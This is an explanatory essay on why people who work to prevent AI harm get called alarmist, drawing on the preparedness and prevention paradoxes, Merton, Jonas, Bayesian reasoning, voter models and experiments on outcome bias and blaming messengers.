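# Why people who try to prevent harm from AI are dismissed as alarmist

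## What the claim is and where its terms come from

A woman with high blood pressure takes a tablet every morning for twenty years and never has a stroke. The tablets may have prevented one, or she may have stayed well without them. She can't point to any moment when they helped her. Sydney University Press' *The paradox of prevention* gives a comic example of the problem by imagining a companion series about prevention to *RPA*, an Australian television series about a hospital. It would have to ask viewers to tune in next week to see whether Betty's blood pressure was still down.

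Sympathisers sometimes say that people who try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) get a reputation as alarmists because, when prevention works, nothing happens, and those who did the work or gave the warning seem to have exaggerated. This explanation combines three claims that need different evidence.

One explanation is that successful prevention goes unnoticed. This is a claim about how people judge events afterwards, and researchers can test it directly. They give two groups the same information about a decision, tell each group a different outcome, and compare how much credit each gives the decision-maker. Elections and public budgets provide a rougher test, since they show whether voters and legislators support spending on protection before a disaster or only on relief after it.

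Another claim is that people who warn of harm suffer socially whatever the outcome. Warners here are people who say, in public or inside an organisation, that a harm is likely enough to act on. Testing the claim requires evidence about what happens to them, such as whether they lose jobs, promotions or friends. That evidence has to include warners whom events proved right, because if only those proved wrong lose standing, the penalty is ordinary accountability.

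The most ambitious claim is that social incentives, rather than weak arguments, explain the dismissal. These incentives include money, status, loyalty to colleagues and the wish to avoid unwelcome news. To support this claim, a researcher would have to show that people who stand to lose from an argument dismiss it more readily than others do, or that careful warnings are dismissed as readily as careless ones. Showing that a critic profits from AI is not enough, because the critic may also have a good reason to reject the argument. People who warn about AI have incentives too, such as attention and funding.

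Any of the three can be true without the others. Hardly anyone notices the engineers who keep tap water clean, but that doesn't lead people to sneer at them. An employee can lose her job for predicting an accident that then happens, even though there was no successful prevention for anyone to overlook. Someone who warns in 2026 of a catastrophe in the 2030s has not yet prevented anything, and the quiet years in between don't show that she succeeded or that she was wrong. If people dismiss her now, it cannot be because successful prevention is invisible.

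### The preparedness paradox and the prevention paradox

In the preparedness paradox, people prepare for a danger, the preparation limits the damage, and observers wrongly conclude from the small damage that the danger was small. Better preparation makes the result more misleading. If a health service contains an outbreak early, there are no mass deaths, and the service has no clear evidence that it needed its budget. Similarly, after a levee has kept a river out of a town for decades, residents may come to think the land behind it doesn't flood and build houses there, which puts more people at risk if the levee fails.

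But the inference is a mistake only if the preparation prevented the harm. Quiet hospitals after a predicted epidemic are equally consistent with effective containment and with a false alarm, meaning a warning of harm that would not have occurred even without preparation. So anyone who invokes the preparedness paradox needs separate evidence that the danger was real.

The phrase is older than its present meaning. It dates back to at least July 1949, when General Omar Bradley, then chief of staff of the US Army, told a congressional subcommittee that a "preparedness paradox" continually confronted military planners. He meant that the country could either spend itself into bankruptcy on defence or spend less and have an army unfit for its missions. In 2017 the consultancy Roland Berger used the phrase to describe a survey of aerospace and defence executives. Almost two thirds felt well prepared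 for geopolitical changes, which they could not influence, but executives felt unprepared for changes in technology, which they could do much more about. The phrase returned during the Covid-19 pandemic, in discussions of whether governments had overreacted. Writers now also apply it to older cases, including the year 2000 computer problem.

During the pandemic, many people used "prevention paradox" to mean this misjudgment of the past, but the term refers to an unrelated finding in epidemiology. Most cases of a disease occur among the many people at low or moderate risk, and only a minority among the few at high risk, because the first group is so much larger. Rose (1981), in *Strategy of prevention*, first formally described this finding, drawing on heart disease.

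Rose later illustrated this with figures on Down's syndrome. The risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000, nearly nineteen times as high, for mothers aged 40 to 44. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all births, and so they had 51% of the affected children. Mothers aged 40 and over had about 1% of the births and 13% of the affected children. A programme only for older mothers would therefore miss most cases. Rose reserved the word "paradox" for an awkward consequence of this pattern, which is that a measure that does a great deal of good for a population offers very little to each person who takes part. Seat belts were one of his examples, since almost everyone who wears one on a given day would have arrived safely without it.

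Even specialists can forget this. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who, just after lecturing on Rose's insight, complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why anyone should bother with people like his friend when there were boy racers about. But slightly fast drivers are numerous and their small risks add up, as his own lecture had explained. John doesn't think irrationality alone explains the resistance, because people have ethical reasons both to protect those in most danger and to do the most good overall, and the two sometimes conflict.

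In Rose's paradox, each individual really does benefit only a little, and can know this before a programme starts, whereas the preparedness paradox is a false belief that forms afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because Rose also wrote about how thankless prevention is. He observed that grateful patients are rare in preventive medicine because success is a non-event, and that many doctors who took up anti-smoking work with enthusiasm lost heart when they succeeded with no more than 5 or 10% of their patients. He also noted that a person who eats differently from his friends to protect his health risks a reputation as a crank or a hypochondriac.

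### Merton's footnote and Jonas's "alarmists"

Neither paradox has much to do with the person who gives the warning, but a footnote by the sociologist Robert Merton does. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) describes an invented bank, the Last National, which is sound until a rumour of insolvency in 1932 leads its depositors to withdraw their money and the bank fails. The rumour was false when it began, and it came true because people believed it. Merton thought this happens only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not alter its orbit.

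In the footnote, Merton called the reverse case the "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction changes people's behaviour so much that the predicted event does not occur. He called the type important but set it aside, referring readers to his 1936 article. Such a prediction is now usually called a "self-defeating prophecy".

Merton also remarked that the prophet of a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning. Conversely, if a regulator warns that a bank will fail and the owners put in more capital in time to save it, the bank's survival looks like proof that she was wrong. In both cases, people judge the prediction by the outcome and forget that the prediction helped cause that outcome.

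A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts, as when a regulator warns that a bank will fail and the owners act in time to save it. The owners may understand that the warning saved the bank, and may even thank the regulator. In this case, the preparedness paradox arises only if they later decide that the bank was never in trouble. The paradox can also arise without a prophecy. For example, a maintenance crew replaces a cracked bolt in a bridge, and the city council later cuts the crew's budget because the bridge has never given any trouble.

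The Book of Jonah contains a very old example of a self-defeating prophecy. Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its inhabitants reform, and God spares the city. Jonah had at first run away from the task because he feared that result.

The German-Jewish philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) wrote that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, and that it would be "the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'" because things did not turn out so badly after all. The sentence comes from his book on ethics in a technological age, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the English edition in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes it.

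The sentence rests on a rule about uncertainty. The long-run effects of modern technology are very hard to foresee, and Jonas drew a new principle from that uncertainty instead of treating it as a reason to wait. He wrote that people should give the prophecy of doom more of a hearing than the prophecy of salvation, in a passage reproduced in German in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Textblatt SS 2018* (2018). Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*, identifies Jonas's Latin formula *in dubio pro malo* as the tersest version, meaning that in doubtful cases people should go by the bad forecast. Jonas's rule is based on the size and permanence of what is at stake. Many technical processes are irreversible once they have begun, and Jonas held that no action may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", in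 which people imagine the consequences of a technology for later generations vividly enough to be moved by them, and then act on that feeling in good time.

Jonas had contemporary alarmists in mind. According to Nielsen-Sikora, he worked on the book from about April 1972, the year in which *The Limits to Growth* appeared, a much-discussed report that described faith in progress itself as potentially destructive. The new academic field of futurology had split by then. Ossip Flechtheim and, later, the Club of Rome were pessimistic about the planet's future, while Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute stressed the opportunities. Jonas did not rely on warnings alone. In a late interview he expressed some hope that people would learn from catastrophes in time. That is a less comfortable thought for anyone who works on prevention, because people can't learn this way from a catastrophe that was prevented.

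The sentence about alarmists is weak evidence, because Jonas makes a moral judgement about derision and gives no data on how often it occurs. His judgement is most convincing when the warning helped avert the harm. If the harm would never have come, the warner may still have acted reasonably on the information available. But if no outcome could count against a warner, careless warners would get the same protection as careful ones. Jonas's rule also helps little when two prophecies of doom call for opposite measures. This is a practical difficulty with AI, because one person warns that fast development will end in disaster and another warns that a slower country will fall under the power of a faster one.

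### Who tries to prevent harm from AI

People who try to prevent harm from AI do very different jobs. Safety researchers study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and how to detect when they don't. Many work at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outside evaluators test those firms' models for dangerous abilities. Security staff guard the models against theft and block users who try to misuse them. Campaigners press for laws, pauses or bans, and officials write and enforce the rules. Critics of present harms document biased decisions about jobs, loans or policing and oppose the use of AI for surveillance.

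These groups disagree, and they sometimes dismiss each other. Some critics who focus on present harms regard talk of human extinction as speculation that distracts from the people AI systems already hurt and flatters AI companies by making their products sound powerful. Some researchers who worry about extinction reply that bias and surveillance are real but small compared with what more capable systems could do. Some campaigners accuse safety researchers inside the companies of making a dangerous race look respectable, and some of those researchers consider the campaigners ill-informed. So someone who warns about one harm can call someone who warns about another an alarmist. Evidence of dismissal is therefore of little use unless it is clear who dismissed whom and over which danger.

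The idea that successful prevention is invisible also explains the dismissal of some of these groups better than others. It applies best to security staff, because the public doesn't see an attack that fails silently. It hardly applies to critics of present harms, who point to damage that has already happened to identifiable people. When listeners dismiss these critics, there must be another explanation.

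### "Alarmist" and "doomer"

To call someone an alarmist is to accuse them of exaggerating a danger, so the word itself implies that their warning is unwarranted. Sometimes the accusation is correct. But counting how often newspapers use the word measures only how widespread the accusation is. "Warner" is the better term while the size of the danger is still in dispute.

Merton, writing about ethnic prejudice, illustrated how such words work with "I am firm, Thou art obstinate, He is pigheaded." The behaviour is the same each time, but the word depends on what the speaker thinks of the person. "Prudent" and "alarmist" can differ in this way. The same writer may use both tones. Jonas's reviewer opens with a joke about "Latter-day Jeremiahs with Ph.D.s", then warns a few lines later that dismissing the doomsayers as one-sided misses the point.

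"Doomer" is a narrower and mostly dismissive label for someone who thinks that AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The word suggests someone who is sure catastrophe is coming and has given up, but people also apply it to those who put the chance at a few per cent and spend their careers trying to lower it. Someone who estimates 5% and someone who estimates 95% may want different policies, and an objection to one view need not apply to the other.

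"Hoax", a word that came up in a dispute over AI in September 2026, is a more serious charge than "alarmist" because it means that the person giving the warning is lying, whereas an alarmist may be sincere. Someone accused of alarmism can respond with evidence about the danger, but that evidence does not settle whether they believed their own warning when they gave it.

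## Why prevented harm is hard to credit, even for a careful observer

Even when everyone accepts that a warner was sincere, they may have little to judge her by except that the harm she warned of didn't happen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, determines how much this should count against her once the relevant probabilities are specified.

### What a quiet year proves

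A security officer at a water company suspects a criminal group is preparing to attack the company's control systems. On the evidence she has, there is a 30% chance the group exists. The company installs defences that would stop an attack 90% of the time. If there is no group, nothing happens whatever the company does. The year passes without an attack.

It helps to imagine 100 companies in the same position. Thirty face a real group, and the defences hold at 27 of them and fail at three. The other 70 were never in danger. So 97 companies have a quiet year, and 27 of those had a real enemy, which is about 28%. As a formula:

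P(threat | quiet) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.27 / 0.97 ≈ 0.28

A careful observer should therefore move from 30% to 28%, which is hardly a change at all.

The finance director has forgotten about the defences. He assumes that a real group would have got through 90% of the time, so only three of the 30 threatened companies would have had a quiet year. Adding the 70 safe ones gives 73 quiet companies, of which three, or about 4%, were threatened. His arithmetic is correct, but the 90% figure is too high, and it leads him to conclude that the officer almost certainly imagined the group.

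So the quiet year neither refutes nor vindicates the officer. Her estimate of the probability of a threat fell slightly, and it could not have risen, because a quiet year is at least as likely without a threat as with one. If she tells the board that the calm proves the defences worked, she is also wrong, because there is still a 72% chance that the company never had an enemy. Only a successful attack would prove her right, but that happens at three companies in 100, and their boards will want to know why the defences failed.

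A long quiet spell is stronger evidence than a short one. If the same odds apply independently each year, ten quiet years should lower the careful observer's estimate from 30% to about 13%. With defences that stop 99% of attacks, ten quiet years would lower it only to 28%. How much the quiet counts against the threat depends on how good the defences were, and the observer can't learn that from the quiet alone. This is a weakness in the warner's position, because the warner can explain away any number of uneventful years by claiming that the precautions were excellent. The warner needs other evidence, such as records of blocked attacks or the experience of similar companies that installed nothing.

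### Why most justified alarms are false

Forecasters call someone well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. When she warns about dangers with a 10% chance, she will usually look wrong even if nobody tries to prevent them, because about nine in ten will not happen. If she gives ten independent warnings of this kind, the chance that none comes true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

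Waiting until harm is more likely than not would be a poor way to avoid the embarrassment of false alarms. A common rule is to act if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of acting. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100, the rule favours acting on any probability above 1%. Someone who acts on 100 alarms, each with a 2% chance of being right, spends $100 and avoids $200 in losses on average, even though about 98 of the alarms are false. If each alarm had a 1% chance of being right, she would break even on average, with about 99 false alarms in 100.

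Randolph Nesse, an American psychiatrist who helped to found evolutionary medicine, used what he called the smoke detector principle to explain why bodily defences such as fear and vomiting so often go off when nothing is wrong. Vomiting needlessly wastes a meal, but keeping down a poison can be fatal. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast for the same reason.

The simple form of the rule above assumes that the precaution always works and that a false alarm wastes nothing beyond the precaution itself. The first assumption matters little, since a precaution that works 90% of the time raises the threshold only from 1% to about 1.1%. The second matters more, because people may stop listening after enough false alarms, and the calculation leaves out that harm. Exaggerating the loss also makes a warning too easy to justify. If the loss is put at a million instead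 of 100, the threshold drops to one in a million, and nearly any warning qualifies. To justify a warning, a warner therefore has to give reasons for the probability, not just describe a terrible outcome.

Her record helps somewhat in judging those reasons, though less than people tend to assume. An exaggerator might say 10% when the true chance is 1%. Ten misses in a row have a 35% chance if she is calibrated and a 90% chance if she exaggerates this much, so they raise the odds that she is exaggerating rather than calibrated by a factor of only about two and a half. Fifty misses in a row have a chance of about 0.5% if she is calibrated and 61% if she exaggerates, so by then a listener has good reason to discount her. But this comparison holds only if people ignored the warnings. If they acted on them, a listener who counts the misses against her is repeating the finance director's error.

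### Voters who cannot see motives or preparations

Voters have the same problem as the water company's board, but they also can't observe the motives of the politicians they are judging. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a formal model of this situation to explain why democracies spend so little on preventing disasters and climate change, where the costs come first and the benefits arrive over many years. Voters in the model are fully rational, and they are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters. They still re-elect those incumbents at very high rates, and they would punish an incumbent who spent more.

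An invented town shows how this can make sense even if nobody underestimates the risk of a flood (the numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gailmard and Patty). A mayor proposes an expensive levee. Some mayors propose levees because the river is dangerous, and others because a friend owns the construction firm. Half of all mayors are honest. The honest ones are careful with money, so only 20% of them would propose a levee this size, against 60% of the crooked ones. Among 100 mayors, ten honest ones and 30 crooked ones would propose it. A voter who hears the proposal should therefore cut her estimate that the mayor is honest from 50% to 25%. If a challenger has a 50% chance of being honest, she should vote for the challenger. Honest mayors who want another term foresee this and hold back, so crooked ones make up an even larger share of those who propose levees, and voters' suspicion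 becomes better founded.

Some people who warn about AI ask for money or rules they could profit from. When a frontier AI company calls for strict safety requirements, a listener may accept that the danger is serious and still suspect that the company wants to shut out smaller rivals. That suspicion is about the company's motives, and it could arise whether or not any harm had been prevented.

Voters may also fail to see the preparation itself. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, use the example of a hurricane. Good politicians prepare well for storms and bad ones do not, but voters can't tell which kind they have until a storm arrives. They initially believe that the incumbent is more likely to be good than a challenger is. If no hurricane comes, they learn nothing and re-elect her. If one comes, they infer from the damage how well she prepared,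 and re-elect her only if she prepared well. If two thirds of incumbents are good, every incumbent wins in the districts without a hurricane, and a third lose in the districts with one.

In the calm districts, the mayor who reinforced the hospitals and the mayor who did nothing get the same reward, so the good mayor's work neither helps nor hurts her. If voters start out expecting the challenger to be better, then by the same logic she loses the election unless a storm comes and gives her a chance to show what she did. Someone who warns of a disaster but has a poor reputation is in a similar position, since only the disaster she hoped to avoid could repair her reputation.

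The hurricane example is deliberately extreme. Ashworth and colleagues use a formal model in which the result voters observe equals (politician's quality − severity of the disaster)^k, plus random noise. When k is 1, voters can add the disaster's effect back in, so disasters have no influence on elections. A more severe disaster makes good and bad politicians easier to tell apart when k is below 1, and harder when k is above 1. There is no general reason to expect one value over another, so a disaster may reveal good preparation in one place and hide it in another. Incumbents do lose votes after disasters outside their control, but for the same reason, this does not on its own prove that voters are irrational.

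Politicians have a reason to favour the kinds of prevention that are easier for voters to see. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a government, its voters and a terrorist organisation. The government can spend on measures that voters see and that block one tactic, such as screening airport passengers. Or it can spend on general measures that work against all tactics but that voters can't see, such as infiltrating a terrorist cell.

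If the government makes hijacking difficult, terrorists can attack trains instead, so part of the money spent on airports shifts attacks to other targets without making the public safer. A government that cared only about security would allow for this and spend more on infiltration. But a government that wants re-election needs voters to see it doing something, so it spends more on visible measures than is best for the public. The distortion is greatest when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, and when politicians care less about security than voters do or are keen to divert public resources to themselves. Bueno de Mesquita argues that voters can reduce the problem by making office more attractive, for example by demanding less of the government in areas other than security, so that politicians have more to lose by failing to protect them.

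So prevention as a whole need not be unpopular. In the counterterrorism model, voters want it and get too much of the part they can see. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* found survey evidence of that demand, with strong support for prevention policies and for candidates who pursue them, even among the groups most opposed. The support survived counterarguments and the prospect of higher taxes. This counts against the idea that the public doesn't value prevention, although what people support in a survey can differ from what they reward in an election. It doesn't contradict Gailmard and Patty outright, because voters can want prevention and still distrust the politician who offers it.

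### Learning from prevention that sometimes fails

Fink, McConnell and Nguyen (2020), in *Learn or react?*, studied people who paid for their own protection and knew how large the danger was. These people had no politician to distrust and could not mistake a quiet year for proof that the danger had never existed, but their support for prevention still fell over time, for a different reason.

In their model, a person knows her chance of falling ill without prevention, but not how much a preventive technology would lower it. She pays for the technology if she expects the reduction to be large enough to justify the cost. In the experiment that tested the model, a healthy participant earned $10 a round, a sick one earned nothing, and prevention cost $1. By the earlier rule about probability, loss and cost, someone who cares only about average earnings should buy prevention if it cuts the risk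 by more than ten percentage points, because a ten-point cut in the chance of losing $10 is worth $1. Surprisingly, people who dislike risk may demand a larger cut, because the worst result is to pay for prevention and fall ill anyway.

She then learns from experience. Suppose, again for illustration, that her risk is 30% and she thinks the technology is equally likely to cut it by 5 or 25 percentage points, so she expects a cut of 15. A healthy round raises her expectation only to about 16, since she would probably have been healthy anyway. A sick round lowers it to about 8, which is below the threshold, and she stops buying. In general, if e is the cut she currently expects and σ² is the variance of her belief about it, her expectation rises by σ²/(1 − p + e) after a healthy round and falls by σ²/(p − e) after a sick one. When illness is fairly rare, the fall is much larger than the rise.

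A person who stops using a preventive technology learns nothing more about how well it works, so if she gives up after an unlucky round, she has no reason to return. People whose opinion of the technology has risen just keep buying it. Over time, the share of people who use it can therefore only stay level or fall, even though it is worth its price.

Fink and colleagues tested this with 679 people at a Harvard laboratory. Participants knew their risk of illness, which was 30, 50 or 70%, but most knew only that a preventive technology they could buy would lower it. The technology cut the risk by 12 or 20 points, either of which was enough for it to pay for itself on average. Each participant faced 15 rounds with one technology and then 15 with another. The share who bought prevention fell from about 79% to about 66% over the first 15 rounds, and from 75% to 69% over the second 15. Encouraging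 messages raised the average purchase rate from 66% to 72%, although they had much less effect in the second set of rounds.

As the model predicts, people who fell ill despite paying for prevention were more likely to stop buying it, and a failure deterred them most when the original risk was low. In the later rounds, a failure rate ten percentage points higher reduced the chance of buying by 3.7 points at the lowest risk and by 2.4 points at the highest. A single failure makes prevention look useless when illness is uncommon, because people expect prevention to fail sometimes only when illness is common. This is discouraging for anyone who guards against rare accidents.

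But participants also did things that a rational learner would not. They gave too much weight to the latest round. In every round, at least 30% of those who had started with prevention but were currently without it went back to it. People who had not bought prevention were also much more likely to buy it after falling ill than after staying healthy, even though they already knew the exact risk.

Uptake fell because participants sometimes saw prevention fail but could not tell its successes from good luck. This differs from the preparedness paradox, because participants could not come to doubt that the danger was real. The stakes were small and the participants unusually well educated, so the size of the decline may not carry over to public life. Still, the experiment separates two effects that are easy to confuse. Visible failures drive people away from prevention, and a period without harm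 gives unprotected people less motivation to take it up.

### Firefighting and maintenance inside firms

Managers often fail to credit people who prevent problems, even though they can see far more of a firm's work than voters can see of a government's. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why. The title is a remark by someone they interviewed. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* quotes it alongside the observation that companies reward the heroes who put out fires and overlook the people who keep fires from starting.

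In their account, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Capability builds slowly through maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects, and it decays if neglected. When output falls short of a target, a manager can press people to work harder, which helps at once, or have them improve the process, which helps more but later. The delay is a few months for a simple machine shop and can be several years for something as complicated as product development.

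Hours are limited, so people under pressure take time from maintenance. In another invented case, a team makes ten units an hour and spends 35 hours a week on production and five on maintenance. If it drops the maintenance, weekly output rises from 350 units to 400. If the neglected machines then lose 3% of their output each month, weekly output is still above 350 after four months but below it after five. By then the manager has had four good months to report, and the shortfall looks like a reason to press people even harder. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. A manager at an electronics plant told them that his supervisors "never had time to make improvements or do preventative maintenance" because they spent all their time keeping the line going.

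Success then seems to confirm the wrong explanation. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, argue that managers tend to blame poor output on lazy or undisciplined workers when the fault lies in the process. A manager who blames the workers applies pressure, and output rises for a while because people skip maintenance. Like Merton's prophet, the manager wrongly takes this result as proof of the original belief, in this case that the workers had been slacking.

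In one case from the same research, someone did get the credit. A new manufacturing manager at the electronics division of a large US carmaker found that a sample product spent 18 days in the factory, and that people added value to it during only about 0.5% of that time. He had every plant calculate and report its own figure. Between 1988 and 1995, the average time from start to finish fell from about fifteen days to less than one, and the division found that it no longer needed two of five planned factories. The company promoted him. The researchers chose this case because it was a dramatic success, so it can't show how often such work is rewarded. But it does suggest that he had an advantage over most people who prevent problems, because he could improve a number that everyone had accepted as bad before he started. People trying to prevent a harm that has never happened don't have a number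 like that to improve.

### Failures that nobody survives to report

Some harms, if not prevented, leave no one to learn from the failure. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short blog post, describes two imaginary civilisations. One watches for asteroids and deflects them. The other spends nothing because it considers the risk too small to worry about. If no asteroid comes, the second civilisation concludes that its policy was right, and if one does come, no one there survives to learn otherwise.

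If 1,000 careless civilisations each had a 20% chance of being destroyed over some period, about 800 would remain at the end, and each could truthfully report that neglect had worked so far. This is an observer selection effect, in which evidence comes only from places where someone is left to collect it. It is a reason to distrust the argument that warnings of catastrophe can be ignored because humanity has ignored them before and is still here.

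Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should distrust a clean record. Suppose that 50 civilisations live where there are no asteroids and another 50 live where asteroids destroy 80% of them. Sixty survive, 50 of them in the safe region, so a survivor who thinks of herself as a random one of those 60 should conclude that she is probably safe. On a stricter view of the selection effect, she can learn nothing from her clean record, because no civilisation can observe its own destruction and she would have seen the same record in either region. The effect is this strong only for disasters that leave no survivors, since survivors of smaller ones can compare what happened to them.

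A civilisation that watches the sky for asteroids can credit prevented harm more easily, because it counts the asteroids it has deflected and can estimate from that count how long it would have lasted without the programme.

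## Experiments on how prevention and warnings are judged

Voters and managers often can't tell what would have happened without prevention, but an experimenter can give participants that information. In a Dutch study, participants learned exactly how many lives a preventive programme saved and the cost per life saved, and they still gave its inventor less credit than other participants gave the inventor of a cure.

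### Prevention and cure at the same price

Meertens, Van de Gaar and colleagues (2013), in *Prevention praised, cure preferred*, had 82 train passengers in the Netherlands fill in a questionnaire about an imaginary professor. Some read that he had developed a course to help smokers quit. Of every 1,000 people who took it, 300 quit because of it, and 25, or one in 40, were saved from dying of lung cancer. The course cost €375 per person, so each life saved cost €15,000. The other passengers read that he had developed an operation for lung cancer patients whom surgeons had been unable to help. It saved one patient in four and cost €3,750, so each life saved again cost €15,000.

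Participants then answered eight questions about how much they appreciated the professor and his invention, for example whether he deserved a pay rise, a promotion or the Nobel Prize. On a scale from 1 to 5, their appreciation averaged 3.77 for the operation and 3.18 for the course. They thought health insurance should cover 63% of the cost of the operation but only 47% of the cost of the course.

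The passengers might have respected surgery more than a training course, so the researchers ran a second experiment, with 122 online volunteers, that replaced the course with an anti-smoking pill that worked equally well and cost the same. The gap was still 0.45, and participants wanted insurers to pay 78% of the cost of the operation and 56% of the cost of the pill.

Participants also considered it more necessary to introduce the operation, and this sense of urgency accounted for part of the gap. Adjusting for it statistically shrank the gap from 0.60 to 0.41 in the first experiment. In the second, adjusting for both urgency and how certain participants were that fewer people would die shrank the gap from 0.44 to 0.16, and a gap of 0.16 could be due to chance in a sample this size. Neither the wait before the benefits appeared nor the number of people treated in vain explained the gap in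 either experiment. But participants answered the questions about urgency after they had rated the professor, so some may have called the operation urgent because they already admired it.

The preference reversed when participants compared the two directly. In both experiments, they leaned slightly towards spending more insurance money on the preventive programme than on the operation. The averages were 2.68 and 2.55 on a scale where 1 meant prevention, 3 meant neither and 5 meant the operation. However, participants had read a full account of only one option and a few words about the other.

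Corso and colleagues had already found a clearer reversal in research on food-borne illness, which Meertens and colleagues describe. Each participant said what they would pay for either a treatment or a preventive measure that lowered the risk of death by the same amount. Those asked about treatment offered far more. But when the same participants chose between a prevention programme and a treatment programme that cost the same and saved the same number of lives, more than 70% chose prevention. In studies where people compare the two directly, including one by Ubel and colleagues (1998), they usually prefer prevention and occasionally value the two equally.

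One explanation is that people who judge something on its own rely on the qualities they can judge without a comparison. A dying patient obviously needs help, but the advantage of never having had cancer may become clear only when compared with having an operation. However, participants in the Dutch experiments expected people to have about the same quality of life after either intervention, which weakens this explanation. Judging programmes separately is still closer to real life, because people usually hear about one at a time, as when a hospital announces a new operation without giving the success rate of a smoking course.

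Both samples were small and unrepresentative, and most participants had a higher education. Answers to the eight questions about appreciation were consistent, but answers to the questions about money were not, and the average donation participants said they would make did not differ reliably between prevention and cure. The operation saved one person in four and the course saved one in 40, so participants may have preferred the better odds rather than cure itself. Meertens and colleagues reply that this difference is inherent in prevention, which nearly always reaches many people who would have stayed well without it. Rose described the same difficulty when he wrote that a preventive measure offers little to each person who takes part.

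These experiments support only the claim that prevention earns less gratitude than cure, at least when people don't compare the two. The results don't depend on the preparedness paradox, because participants knew that the course saved lives and so could not have concluded afterwards that the danger had been small. Participants also didn't scorn the professor who worked on prevention. His average score was above the middle of the scale in both experiments, and participants had no occasion to call him an alarmist.

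### Outcome bias and near misses

People often judge a precaution, or a decision to skip one, by what happened next rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Psychologists call this way of judging decisions outcome bias, and Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead with the operation.

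Participants rated this decision higher when they read that the man survived than when they read that he died. The risk was 8% in both versions, and participants knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so the outcome should have made no difference. In other versions, they considered the decision-maker more competent after a good outcome, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. When asked, participants agreed that outcomes should not count. Aiyer, Feldman and colleagues repeated the first experiment in 2023 with a larger online sample and found the same effect.

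In ordinary life, observers rarely know what the decision-maker knew, so it is often sensible to learn from outcomes. If a surgeon's patients keep dying, she may well be a poor surgeon. Participants in the experiment were given all the information in advance, so they did not have this reason to rely on the outcome.

Baron and Hershey also described gambles for money in which participants learned what the rejected option would have paid. Participants judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly. This suggests that people who work on prevention can get credit for an avoided loss if observers can see it. But observers usually can't see what would have happened without the preventive action.

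A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors' staff to assess a fictional project manager, Chris. Under time pressure, Chris had skipped a peer review and not investigated a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the mission was saved by where the Sun happened to be. In a third, the same problem occurred with the Sun in the wrong place, and the spacecraft was lost.

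Participants rated Chris about as well after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and worse after the loss. The near miss showed that the flaw was real, so it was stronger evidence against Chris than the smooth mission was, but participants didn't take this into account. An engineer who had argued for the peer review would have gained nothing from being right about the flaw.

People who escape harm by luck can also become more willing to take the same risk again. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, although the researchers had given everyone the same probability of damage.

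But a near miss does not always reassure people. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later studied decisions about storm insurance in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). Participants who learned that previous hurricanes had spared their house were less inclined to protect themselves. When the description also made clear how close the damage had come, this effect disappeared or reversed. So a safety officer who wants colleagues to learn from a near miss has good reason to describe in some detail the accident that almost happened.

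Outcome bias can also favour people who warn. Someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right, and observers who look only at the result may credit her with foresight, however careless her reasoning. The same bias works against someone who warns carefully if the harm doesn't happen.

### Bearers of bad news

Bias about decisions does not explain why people would dislike the person who warns them. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, approached that question by studying reactions to people who deliver bad news but did not cause it. In their first experiment, participants could win an extra $2 if a research assistant drew the right kind of number, odd or even, from a hat. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost found the colleague less likeable than winners did (Warren, 2019, *“Shooting the messenger” is a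 psychological reality*).

Ten further experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, participants imagined that one nurse gave them the result of a skin biopsy and another was there to book a follow-up appointment. When the result was bad, they liked the first nurse less, but not the second, so the bad news didn't make them dislike everyone present. Another experiment distinguished this dislike from people's irritation at hearing something they disagree with.

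John and colleagues propose that people want to make sense of chance events and look for someone to hold responsible. In line with this idea, participants disliked the messenger more when the news was unexpected. In one scenario, an airline employee announced a three-hour delay. Participants judged the employee more harshly if another plane had taken their departure slot, which seemed unjust, than if the flights would still leave in the scheduled order.

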